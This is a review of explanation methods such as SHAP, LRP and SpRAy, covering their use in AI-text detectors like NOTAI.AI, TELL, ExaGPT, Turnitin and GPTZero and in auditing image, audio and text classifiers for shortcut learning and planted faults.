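*NOTAI.AI*, by Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, first appeared in March 2026 and describes a web page where users paste in a text. The software calculates 22 features. Fifteen describe style, such as average word length and the share of commas, six measure how predictable the sentences are to a language model, and one is the score from an existing neural detector. A model made of many small decision trees combines them into a probability that AI wrote the text. SHAP then calculates how much each feature contributed, and the page lists the features that counted most towards AI and towards human authorship. It can also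 show an explanation written by a language model.

This version of SHAP needs no random sampling, so the scores should be stable between runs. They also describe the tree model accurately, adding up to its output almost exactly. But the two features with the most influence on average, sentence predictability and the neural detector's score, both come from other black-box models. A user who learns that the neural detector gave a high score still doesn't know why. That detector gave 27.6% of the human texts a score of 0.5 or more.

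The page also lets users subtract a feature's contribution and see the adjusted probability. Suppose a text scores 2.0 on the model's log-odds scale, equivalent to 88%, and long words contribute 1.2 of that. Subtracting that contribution leaves 0.8, or 69%. The page warns users that the software only does this subtraction and doesn't rerun the detector on a text with shorter words.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues had two language models judge whether 500 of the written explanations matched the SHAP scores and feature values, not whether the detector was right. One judge, from the same Gemma family as the model that wrote the explanations, passed 98.6%. The other, Qwen, passed 94.5% of the 454 for which it gave a usable answer. The two agreed in 93.8% of cases, but they would have agreed almost as often if they had passed explanations at random at the same rates. The published rates imply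 that, among the 454, Qwen failed 25 explanations and Gemma failed seven, and only two of these were the same. The explanations may well be mostly accurate, but the judges' verdicts are a poor guide to which ones are inaccurate. No users took part, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that the page improves anyone's judgement.

### Evidence built into the detector

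Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, object that methods like these produce a score first and try to explain it afterwards. They retrained a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to copy out a document, mark passages that suggest a human or AI author, give a reason for each, and finish with a verdict. In one example, their system, TELL, marks a contradiction about which computer is the server in a text on file sharing. A teacher can check this, whereas nobody can check a weight of 0.05 on the word "contract". But people contradict themselves too, so confirming the contradiction doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

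TELL writes its reasons before its verdict, but the verdict may not depend on them. GPT-5.5 wrote most of the first training examples while comparing the human and AI-edited versions of a text, and in later training the researchers sometimes gave TELL the correct label. TELL therefore learned partly by finding reasons for an answer it already had. Researchers could test whether the verdict depends on the reasons by changing them and checking whether the verdict changes.

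Creo and Ranganath compared TELL's comments on 200 documents with comments by human experts, five for each document. Five language models judged the comments on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility, and chose TELL's in 72.3% of comparisons on average. One judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the model TELL is built from, and another was also from OpenAI. Without those two, the average is 69.7%, though language models may favour writing by other language models.

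The researchers could not afford a human evaluation, and they acknowledge that explanations can anchor people to a wrong answer. TELL carries this risk because it still makes mistakes, catching 63.8% of AI texts when set to flag 1% of human texts, and because its training rewarded reasons that another language model rated as credible. When TELL wrongly flags a human text, a persuasive reason could do more harm than a percentage alone.

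*ExaGPT* (Koike, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) explains its verdicts by showing users similar passages from a store of texts whose origin is known. The software splits a new text into short passages, finds the ten most similar stored passages for each, and calculates the share of those ten that AI wrote. The average of these shares determines the verdict. For example, if a text has four passages, and AI wrote 9, 8, 3 and 6 of their ten matches, its score is 0.65. Users see the matches, so the explanation consists of the evidence that produced the score. This largely answers the Vienna objection about faithfulness, although the software still uses a neural network to determine which passages count as similar.

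Koike and colleagues also tested people. Participants saw a detector's verdict with its evidence and decided whether the verdict was correct, which is closer to a teacher's task than predicting the detector's output. They judged 96 cases for each of four detectors, and half of the verdicts were wrong. They were right 61.5% of the time with ExaGPT's matches, compared with 47.9% with SHAP highlights on a RoBERTa detector. The SHAP result is no better than guessing, which supports the Vienna team's advice on a task that their study did not cover.

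However, the participants were two students and two researchers, all with a background in language processing. They made 59 correct judgements with ExaGPT and 46 with SHAP, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time even if every judgement were independent. The texts and the detectors' mistakes also differed between detectors, and some mistakes may have been easier to spot. No group saw a verdict without evidence. A detector worth using is also wrong much less than half the time. If it were right in 95% of cases, a teacher who accepted every verdict would do far better than 61.5%.

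ExaGPT also depends on suitable texts in its store. Koike and colleagues measured how often it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, where 50% is chance. With Wikipedia texts in the store, it did so 98.3% of the time on other Wikipedia texts but 54.1% of the time on how-to articles. A store covering all four kinds of text they tested raised the average to 95.9%. A school would probably need to include student essays in the store.

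### Using SHAP to find out why detectors fail

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, used SHAP for inspection, the use the Vienna team recommends. They wanted to know whether detectors with high benchmark scores recognise AI writing or only peculiarities of the benchmark. They described each text with 30 measures, such as sentence length and number of paragraphs, and trained four kinds of classifier on each of two datasets, PAN CLEF and COLING. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction. COLING is broader and includes Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and scientific papers.

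The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision P, the share of flagged texts that AI wrote, with recall R, the share of AI texts that the detector flagged. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), here multiplied by 100. The last row, calculated from the make-up of the datasets, shows what a detector would score by flagging every text.

| Classifier | PAN CLEF, tested on PAN CLEF | PAN CLEF, tested on COLING | COLING, tested on COLING | COLING, tested on PAN CLEF |
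|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |
| Flag every text | 78 | 77 | 77 | 78 |

Detectors trained on PAN CLEF lost between 19 and 30 points on COLING. Those trained on COLING lost almost nothing on PAN CLEF, which Pudasaini and colleagues suggest may be because COLING is more diverse. The last row supports another explanation, that these detectors were poor to begin with. F1 doesn't count the human texts a detector correctly clears, so a useless detector can score near 80. In a test on 10,000 COLING texts, the random forest wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, or 74%.

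The SHAP results suggested what had gone wrong. On PAN CLEF, the most influential feature was the variety of parts of speech. On COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how far a file-compression program could shrink the text. Pudasaini and colleagues then counted the paragraphs. Human texts that the random forest classified correctly had a median of 17, while those it wrongly flagged had a median of one, the same as the AI texts it correctly flagged. Paragraph count reflects formatting, so this looks like a shortcut, similar to the web-crawling leftovers that the Vienna team removed from its data. Many of the misclassified texts were also very short, which left little text to measure.

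Removing the paragraph breaks from human texts and measuring how many more the detector flags would be a better check than counting. Many of the 30 measures also overlap, such as word count and number of different words, so two models can rank them differently while relying on much the same information. When the researchers combined the four classifiers trained on PAN CLEF and tested them on a third dataset, the average F1 was 94.61, compared with 64.0 for the best single PAN CLEF classifier. This result fits poorly with the conclusion that the detectors learned only the quirks of their datasets.

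Testing on other data was enough to reveal the drop in performance, without any feature explanations. SHAP pointed to a cause, but nobody compared it with simpler ways of finding one. Human texts in COLING average 7.1 paragraphs and AI texts average 3.8, a difference that an inspector might have noticed without SHAP. The study therefore shows that SHAP can be useful for inspection, but not how much it adds.

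Pudasaini and colleagues also recommend that institutions require explanations of individual decisions. They released software that provides them, but did not test whether the explanations help anyone judge an essay. There is better support for their advice that institutions never punish students automatically based on a score. For example, Stowe and Patil found that detectors generally performed poorly on new human-written texts in high-risk fields.

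### What commercial detectors show teachers

Turnitin, one of the most widely used detectors in education, gives teachers a percentage and highlights the passages it classifies as AI-written. The highlights don't show which features of the writing led to that classification. According to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*, the software shows neither the percentage nor the highlights for results from 1% to 19%, because false alarms are more common in that range. Students can see the report if their instructor shares it.

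GPTZero's Advanced Scan is closer to feature attribution. GPTZero explained in October 2026 that yellow sentences pushed the result towards "AI" and green ones towards "human", with darker colours for stronger effects. Adam acknowledges in *How We're Making Advanced Scan Highlighting Even More Accurate* that an earlier version was unstable, since editing a sentence in the conclusion could change the highlighting in the introduction. GPTZero now analyses each sentence only within a section of several hundred words. Adam illustrates the improvement with example documents but gives no measurements of stability or faithfulness.

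GPTZero also explains important sentences in words, using labels such as "Mechanical Precision" and "Personal Tone". Thomas, in *Introducing Natural Language Explanations in Advanced Scan*, describes how the company found these features by comparing human and AI texts. A separate classifier that used only these features was about 90% accurate, which shows that they help to distinguish the two kinds of text, but not that GPTZero's main detector uses them. A sentence could therefore be yellow for one reason while the written explanation gives another. Goldfarb, in *Inside Our New ‘Compare with AI Text’ Tool*, concedes that the detector's inner workings don't necessarily correspond to familiar ideas such as triteness.

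Another GPTZero feature highlights words and phrases that are more common in AI writing. Schmalz and Tack (2025), in *Can GPTZero’s AI Vocabulary Distinguish Between LLM-Generated and Student-Written Essays?*, independently tested GPTZero's published lists of these terms by training simple classifiers on them. With all 245 terms, the better classifier was 75.5% accurate on student and ChatGPT essays, but 52.2% accurate when the AI essays came from Claude, where guessing would be 50% accurate. The AI essays came from older models, and the test covered the word lists, not GPTZero's full detector. Still, a teacher who looked only for these words would miss most of the Claude essays.

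A newer feature marks ten habits of style, such as listing things in threes. In *Introducing AI Patterns*, Thomas warns that a pattern is "not proof of AI authorship" and can also appear in writing that the detector classifies as human. In *How should I review the AI Writing report?*, Turnitin similarly advises educators to treat the overall score as one data point and weigh it against what they know of the student and their work. GPTZero says a result should not be the only basis for discipline.

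A detector's highlighted sentences come from the same model as its verdict, so they are not a second piece of evidence and don't satisfy this advice. If the model has misclassified a student's style as AI writing, the highlights will mark that style. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026), which describes another detector that scores individual words, nonetheless presents such scores as additional evidence for educators reviewing flagged work. Highlights are more useful for starting a conversation, as GPTZero recommends to teachers. A teacher can ask the student about a highlighted sentence, and the student's answer or earlier drafts would be new evidence.

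## Finding faults in datasets with explanations

The strongest evidence that explanations are useful for inspection comes from auditors who changed a highlighted feature, reran the classifier and found faults that high accuracy had hidden.

### The horse tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was an older design that summarises a picture's patches as a list of statistics called a Fisher vector. Both recognised horses very well. According to heat maps of their decisions, the network relied on the horse and rider, but the Fisher-vector classifier relied mainly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text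 naming the picture's source. This text set them apart from the rest of the collection. Nobody had noticed it, since people rarely look through a dataset of that size.

The researchers then tested this suspicion in two ways. Cutting the text out of horse photographs markedly lowered the Fisher-vector classifier's score for "horse" but hardly changed the network's. Pasting the text onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The second test matters because removing part of a picture can lower a score just by damaging the picture. Researchers call this kind of shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

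The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the score for a class and passes it back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit with a share of 0.6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 0.4 and 0.2. The scores that reach the pixels add up to the original class score.

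Reading such maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a procedure called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) to sort them. It computes a map for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and measures how similar each one is to the others. It then groups maps that are similar to one another and different from the rest. SpRAy estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities. If the maps fell into four groups with no similarity between the groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so four groups show up instead as a jump in size after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue. A person then looks at pictures from each group and works out what they have in common.

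SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher-vector classifier's horse pictures. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it relied on the source text, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The researchers already knew about the text from single heat maps, but the clustering showed how much the classifier relied on it.

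SpRAy's main discovery was a fault in the neural network, which had looked like the sound model of the two. The network accepts only square pictures, so software fills in the missing edges. In aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the filling method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this fault.

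### Faults that many classifiers inherit

Developers now often build classifiers on top of a large model that has learned, without labels for any particular task, to turn pictures into lists of numbers. A shortcut in the shared model can affect every classifier that uses it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts with BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. BiLRP scores pairs of patches, one from each picture, by how much they add to the similarity.

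One case was a COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The healthy scans in the test came from two collections. The classifier got all 45 from the first right but wrongly labeled 40% of the 25 from the second as COVID-19. The second collection had also supplied all the COVID-19 scans. According to BiLRP, PubMedCLIP treated COVID-19 scans as similar largely because of writing on them. This may explain the errors, since writing could not separate sick from healthy patients within the second collection. An auditor who knew where each scan came from could have found the high error rate without any explanation, but BiLRP could indicate a likely cause without that information.

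Kauffmann and colleagues also changed suspected features and measured the effect. The table gives accuracy for the photographs and F1 for the manufacturing defects.

| Model and task | Suspected feature | Original test | Changed test | Changed test after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | Logo in the corner | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, fish | People in the picture | 82.2% | 78.6% | – |
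| BarlowTwins, fish | People in the picture | 83.1% | 75.6% | – |
| Ordinary labelled training, fish | (comparison) | 86.2% | 84.2% | – |
| D2Neighbors, defects | Very fine detail | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defects | Very fine detail | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

For the truck test, the researchers put a logo on every picture so that the logo no longer indicated the type of truck. They repaired CLIP by removing the internal feature maps that responded most to text. The fish test is harder to interpret because it kept only pictures with people in them, which may be harder to classify. An ordinary supervised network also lost two points on these pictures. SimCLR's drop of 3.6 points is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, while BarlowTwins' drop of 7.5 is more convincing.

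D2Neighbors, a defect detector, flags a product if its photograph differs greatly from every photograph of a defect-free product. The explanations showed that it used the defects, but also very fine detail in the background. Switching to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, raised the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed from 4% to 26%. A factory could cause the same failure by improving its software in this way. Slightly blurring the photographs before they reached the detector fixed the problem.

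### The audit procedure

The steps in these cases amount to a procedure that works for other kinds of data too:

1. Collect explanations of many decisions, including correct ones. A classifier that uses a shortcut gives right answers for as long as the shortcut holds, so its errors alone may not reveal it.
2. Group similar explanations and look at examples from each group.
3. State a hypothesis that a test could refute, such as "the classifier answers 'horse' because of the text in the corner".
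4. Intervene on the suspected feature. Remove it where it occurs, add it where it doesn't, and leave everything else alone.
5. Repair the data or the model, retrain if necessary, and test on data in which the feature no longer predicts the label. An ordinary test set usually contains the same shortcut, so a repaired model can score worse on it than the faulty one.

The fourth step matters most, and it works regardless of where the hypothesis came from. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the procedure for text classifiers without using feature attribution. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as short code that can be run on any text. The software keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label both in one part of the data and in a part held back for checking.

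One of their datasets, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide how the two sentences relate, for instance whether the second contradicts the first. The odds that a pair is labeled "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when it contains the word "never". This pattern is in the dataset, and a classifier trained on that data may or may not use the word.

UNMASK screens for whether a classifier uses a pattern by checking texts that contain the pattern but don't have its usual label. Suppose 400 pairs contain "never" but aren't contradictions, and the classifier labels 60 of them (15%) as contradictions. Among 4,000 comparable pairs without the word, it makes the same mistake on 200 (5%). The two-proportion test divides the difference between the error rates, p₁ − p₂, by √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where p is the error rate for both groups combined and n₁ and n₂ are the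 group sizes. The result here is about 8.1, and chance alone would rarely produce a value above 2.

However, pairs with "never" may also differ from the others in other ways, such as length, so UNMASK puts patterns with significant results through a further test. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The software checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. UNMASK then measures how much the classifier's probability for the suspected label changes when each text is rewritten, and uses a paired t-test to determine whether the average fall is larger than chance would explain.

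Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to two classifiers trained on MNLI. They confirmed that BERT used nine of ten suspected patterns, while RoBERTa used six and was unaffected by the cues for "contradiction" that misled BERT. The dataset alone could not have revealed this difference. On film reviews, none of the patterns that passed the earlier statistical checks was used, and correcting for them anyway didn't help. When a text contained several suspected patterns, the rewriting usually removed them together, so the change in probability may not be due to any single one.

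Ravuru and Srivastava also retrained the classifiers on balanced groups of texts with and without each confirmed pattern. This raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a test designed to catch classifiers that rely on shortcuts such as word overlap.

### Repairing the data

Correcting a model leaves the shortcut in the dataset for the next model to learn. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) tried to remove it from the pictures instead. Their method, DictXAI, describes each picture x as a weighted sum of dictionary elements dⱼ, plus a remainder. It chooses the weights αⱼ to minimise ½‖Σαⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λΣ|αⱼ|, where the second term keeps the number of elements in use small. For handwritten digits, it learned 800 elements, most of which resemble short pen strokes. An attribution method such as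 LRP then scores the elements instead of the pixels. Subtracting αⱼdⱼ from a picture removes one element and leaves the strokes around it largely intact.

The researchers added a watermark to every "6" in the training data, trained a classifier, removed the elements that overlapped most with the watermark, and trained a new classifier on the cleaned pictures. They tested it on digits where the watermark was equally common in every class. For a stripe, a dotted line and a small signature, the new classifier came within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of one trained on clean data. Removing square patches chosen by Shapley values was much less successful, and gave no improvement over the faulty model for the stripe and the dotted line.

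An auditor is unlikely to get results this good. The researchers knew where the watermark was and gave the software a mask showing its location, so the experiment tested only the repair of a known fault. They also tried removing many different amounts and reported the best accuracy on the test set. Someone with a real dataset would have to choose the amount without such a test set, or build one first. Still, cleaning the pictures is worth trying when many models will be trained on the same data.

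### Two audits of sound and text

The same approach works for sound. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to only the recordings labelled "happy" in a collection of emotional speech. A classifier's AUC for happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943. This AUC is the chance that a random happy recording gets a higher "happy" score than a random recording of another emotion. Anyone who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the classifier had improved.

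The researchers explained decisions much as LIME does, but instead of deleting words, they divided each recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces and silenced some at random. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. Here, AUC is the chance that a piece with coughing gets a higher importance score than a piece without. In one example, the added cough also had some importance for a classifier trained on the original recordings, probably because those recordings contained few coughs. A highlighted cough is therefore a reason to check the training data, but it doesn't prove that the data contain a shortcut.

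Bolaños and colleagues also showed that a common faithfulness test, which deletes the parts an explanation scores highest, can lead an auditor to choose the wrong explanation method. On drum recordings, where they knew the position of each drum hit, SHAP was the worst method at locating the hits the classifier had to count, but it did best on this test.

The researchers knew about the coughs in advance because the fault was planted. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found an oddity they had not planted in the data used to train the language model Tulu-3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal values as a long list in which few entries are active at a time. Each entry tends to respond to one recognisable idea, and another language model names it. This lets researchers check each text for thousands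 of ideas at once.

The researchers then looked for ideas that occur together more often than chance would predict, and filtered out obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". In 10,000 training examples, they found that "hope" was unusually common in answers to mathematical prompts. They read those examples and found the phrase "I hope it is correct". When they wrote new prompts, Tulu-3 used the phrase when answering questions with several parts and a named character, including some about programming. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same family of models, never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training answers.

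This is a good example of following a strange pattern in data to a confirmed effect on a model. Jiang and colleagues also asked a language model to find unexpected correlations in the same data, and it missed the pattern. But sparse autoencoders label texts and don't attribute a classifier's decision to its input, so the case supports inspection with interpretable tools in general more than it supports LIME or SHAP. Counting repeated phrases might also have turned up "I hope it is correct", although it would not have shown which prompts trigger the phrase.

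### Audits that began with simpler tests

Researchers have found some of the most serious faults in datasets by withholding the information a classifier should need. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label reached an F1 score of 1.000, because real and fake articles never share a subject label. The name of the news agency Reuters appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In an ordinary test set, 19.4% of the articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

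The Reuters tag looks like the same kind of fault as the horse tag, and a list of influential words would probably have exposed it. But when Verma removed the tag, the subject labels and the duplicates, F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 words with the greatest weight still left F1 at 0.926. The classifier could recognise the publishers' style from many weak signs, and no short list of features can describe that style. An auditor who found "Reuters" in an explanation, confirmed its effect and deleted it might wrongly think the dataset was repaired.

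Testing on other data was more informative. Three classifiers trained on the news articles ranked true and false statements little better than chance on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked claims, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.57. Part of this failure may be because LIAR contains short claims instead of articles. Within the news collection, testing on new topics lowered F1 from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Most of that fall came from a different mix of real and fake articles, and restoring the original mix raised F1 to 0.9427.

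In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) applied similar tests to five collections of clinical speech. They trained classifiers on the silent parts of recordings or on the first second, which often contains no speech by the patient. In the TORGO collection, a classifier using one set of sound features identified speakers with dysarthria, a speech disorder, better from silence (F1 of 0.90) than from full recordings (0.82). In another collection, the classifier identified the recording location from silence with an F1 of up to 0.89.

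The TORGO figures need some care because the dataset has 15 speakers, so a test set of about 20% contains roughly three people. For depression, a classifier using one set of features scored 0.66 on full recordings and 0.67 on silence, but calling everyone healthy would score about 0.66 if the test set had the same proportion of healthy people as the whole collection. These scores are not evidence of a shortcut, because the classifier had learned almost nothing from speech or silence.

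Jouaiti and Ma then calculated Shapley values for TORGO, which pointed to loudness. This was a sensible lead, since loudness depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. They equalised the loudness of the recordings and trained again, but the score on silence was 0.92, no lower than before, and other features now had the highest Shapley values. The first classifier may have relied on loudness, and the second on another trace of the recording conditions. The explanation could therefore be accurate about one model without identifying a change that would repair the data.

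### How well the approach holds up

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Delzer and Bender (2026), compared five ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on shortcuts. The conditions were difficult, with few training pictures and a very strong shortcut that was also present in the data used to choose settings. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. This supports using explanations, but the methods vary, and the most reliable one doesn't use heat maps.

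*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), a method that edits a picture until the classifier changes its answer. A person or another model then checks whether the right feature has changed. For example, suppose a classifier of hair colour has seen few blond men. When the software edits a picture of a blond woman until the classifier answers "not blond", it may produce a blond man. This reveals that the classifier is using gender as a shortcut. The person labels the new picture "blond" and it is added to the training data, which helps to correct the fault.

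Bender and colleagues argue that heat maps can miss shortcuts that involve size, position or overall colour, and can't highlight something that is absent. This fits LIME's difficulty with sepia photographs. However, Bender helped to develop CFKD and co-wrote the study that ranked it first, so a comparison by other researchers would be valuable.

The other four methods need to know which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to find them with SpRAy, the clustering procedure from the horse case, but it struggled when the features were complex or one group was very small. This is a serious limit, because the pictures that break a shortcut are often rare. The shortcut in the horse case was easier to find because it was a visible line of text in the corner of a fifth of the horse pictures. A group of only a handful of pictures also can't show reliably which correction worked best.

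### What explanations add to cheaper tests

Withholding information, removing duplicates and comparing results by source should come first, because they take little time and can reveal a fault without anyone having to interpret a heat map. They depend on someone thinking of the right test. A researcher who suspects background noise can train a classifier on silence, but nobody had thought to test the blue edges of aeroplane pictures or the method used to shrink photographs of products. In those cases researchers got the idea from explanations, and the intervention that followed took little effort.

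Once a simpler test has found a failure, explanations can also narrow down its cause, as they did with the writing on X-rays. SHAP helped in the same way in the audit of text detectors by pointing to paragraph counts. The TORGO and Reuters cases show that many other causes may be able to take the place of the first one found.

It is unknown how often explanations lead auditors to a real fault. Klaus-Robert Müller of the Technical University of Berlin co-authored the horse, X-ray and digit studies, and in each the researchers chose cases that illustrate methods they had helped to develop. Researchers also have little reason to publish an audit in which heat maps did not help them find a fault. In the cases with planted faults, the researchers knew what to look for, which gave them a clear advantage over participants in controlled tests who had to find a fault without being told what it was.

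## Can people find planted faults with explanations?

The auditors who found the horse tag and the blue edges of the aeroplane pictures knew their tools well and chose which cases to publish. Experiments with planted faults are a fairer test because they count failures as well as successes. Researchers plant a fault in a classifier, usually by altering its training data, and confirm that it is there. They can then check whether explanations of the faulty model differ from those of a sound one, and whether people who see the explanations notice anything wrong. The two results can differ, since a heat map may show a fault that nobody recognises.

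### Four faults and 54 testers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) distinguish between faults in the training data, in the model's internal values and in the inputs a finished model receives. They planted four faults in image classifiers and tried 15 attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What the heat maps showed |
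|---|---|---|
| Background shortcut | Put every bird on the same kind of sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Mostly the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures | Much the same as with correct labels |
| Damaged model | Replaced layers of a trained network with random values, from the top down | Hardly any change with several methods |
| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothes to models trained on other things, such as digits | Often much the same as for a model trained on clothes |

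The classifier relied heavily on the background, giving the matching answer 97% of the time when shown backgrounds with no animal in them. The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that put all the importance on the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, including LIME (0.59) and SHAP (0.58). Two others scored below 0.08, but they did best, with 0.89 and 0.98, against a looser target that took account of each method's own map of the empty background. Scores against the looser target partly measure whether a method agrees with itself, so the first target gives better evidence. By that standard, most of the methods revealed the shortcut.

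Wrong labels were harder to see. The researchers made heat maps of the same picture for two models, one that had learned the correct label and one that had learned the wrong label, and the two maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. A heat map shows which pixels affected a model's output, and the pixels of a dog can affect the output just as much when the model has learned to label the dog as a bird.

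The damaged models exposed a defect in some explanation methods. Guided backpropagation and one variant of LRP, the family of methods used in the horse audit, produced almost the same map after the top layers had lost everything they had learned. These methods pass importance back through the network by multiplying it by one matrix per layer, and they keep mostly positive values. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that the product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ. Multiplying uvᵀ by any starting vector w gives the pattern u scaled by the number vᵀw. The top layers determine w, so they can brighten or dim the map but can hardly change its shape.

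When a model trained on digits was given pictures of clothes, its maps looked fairly similar to those from a model trained on clothes (similarity scores of 0.41 to 0.92). But for ten of the 15 methods, the two models' pixel rankings had almost no correlation. A person looking at the maps might therefore miss a difference that a program comparing the rankings could have detected.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Each tester saw photographs, the model's answers and heat maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives median ratings for three methods. The gradient method scores each pixel by how much the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages these pixel scores over noisy copies of the picture, and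 integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a blank picture to the real one.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers rejected the model with wrong labels, the damaged model and the model that faced unfamiliar breeds, mainly because the answers were wrong and rarely because of the heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using attributions. This is a little harsh, because people know enough about dogs to see that the answers are wrong without a heat map. For the model that had learned a shortcut, most testers said that the map didn't highlight the part they expected, and the median rating fell from 4 to 2 with two of the three methods. Some testers still recommended the model, so the maps raised doubts but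 didn't persuade everyone to reject it. No group saw the answers without heat maps, so the study can't show how much of the doubt came from the maps.

### When the inspector does not know what to look for

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew to look at the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) considered an engineer who inherits a classifier of knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. In each collection, they linked one class to a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

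To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the tag to pictures that the model had put in other classes and measured the share it then put in the linked class. They counted a model as faulty if this share was above 85% and as sound if it was below 10%.

The faulty models' heat maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but so did the maps from models without the fault. The table shows how closely each kind of map resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag.

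| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, sound | Knees, faulty | Knees, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the scores of three of the four methods differed by at most 0.05 between the two models, and the gradient method highlighted the tag slightly more for the model that didn't use it. An inspector who trusted these maps could easily blame a sound model. Inspectors can avoid this mistake as the auditors did, by adding or removing the tag and running the model again.

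To test whether maps reveal a shortcut that isn't in the picture, the researchers compared the faulty and sound models' maps of pictures without the tag. They concluded that the maps don't reveal the shortcut. Their figures clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, where the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.64 to 0.75. For the other methods it was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But an inspector who has only the faulty model can't make this comparison, and an odd-looking map of an untagged hand would be unlikely to make them suspect a tag.

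*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) has a simple example of the same problem. A classifier learned to recognise sheep by a patch that researchers had added to the training pictures, and then often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not explain these errors because the patch was missing from the misclassified pictures. The paper recommends tracing such errors back to the training pictures that influenced them, where the patch is visible. Shortcuts in real datasets may be easier to find because, as Delzer and Bender note, test data often contain them too, but inspectors still have to notice them among everything else that the maps highlight.

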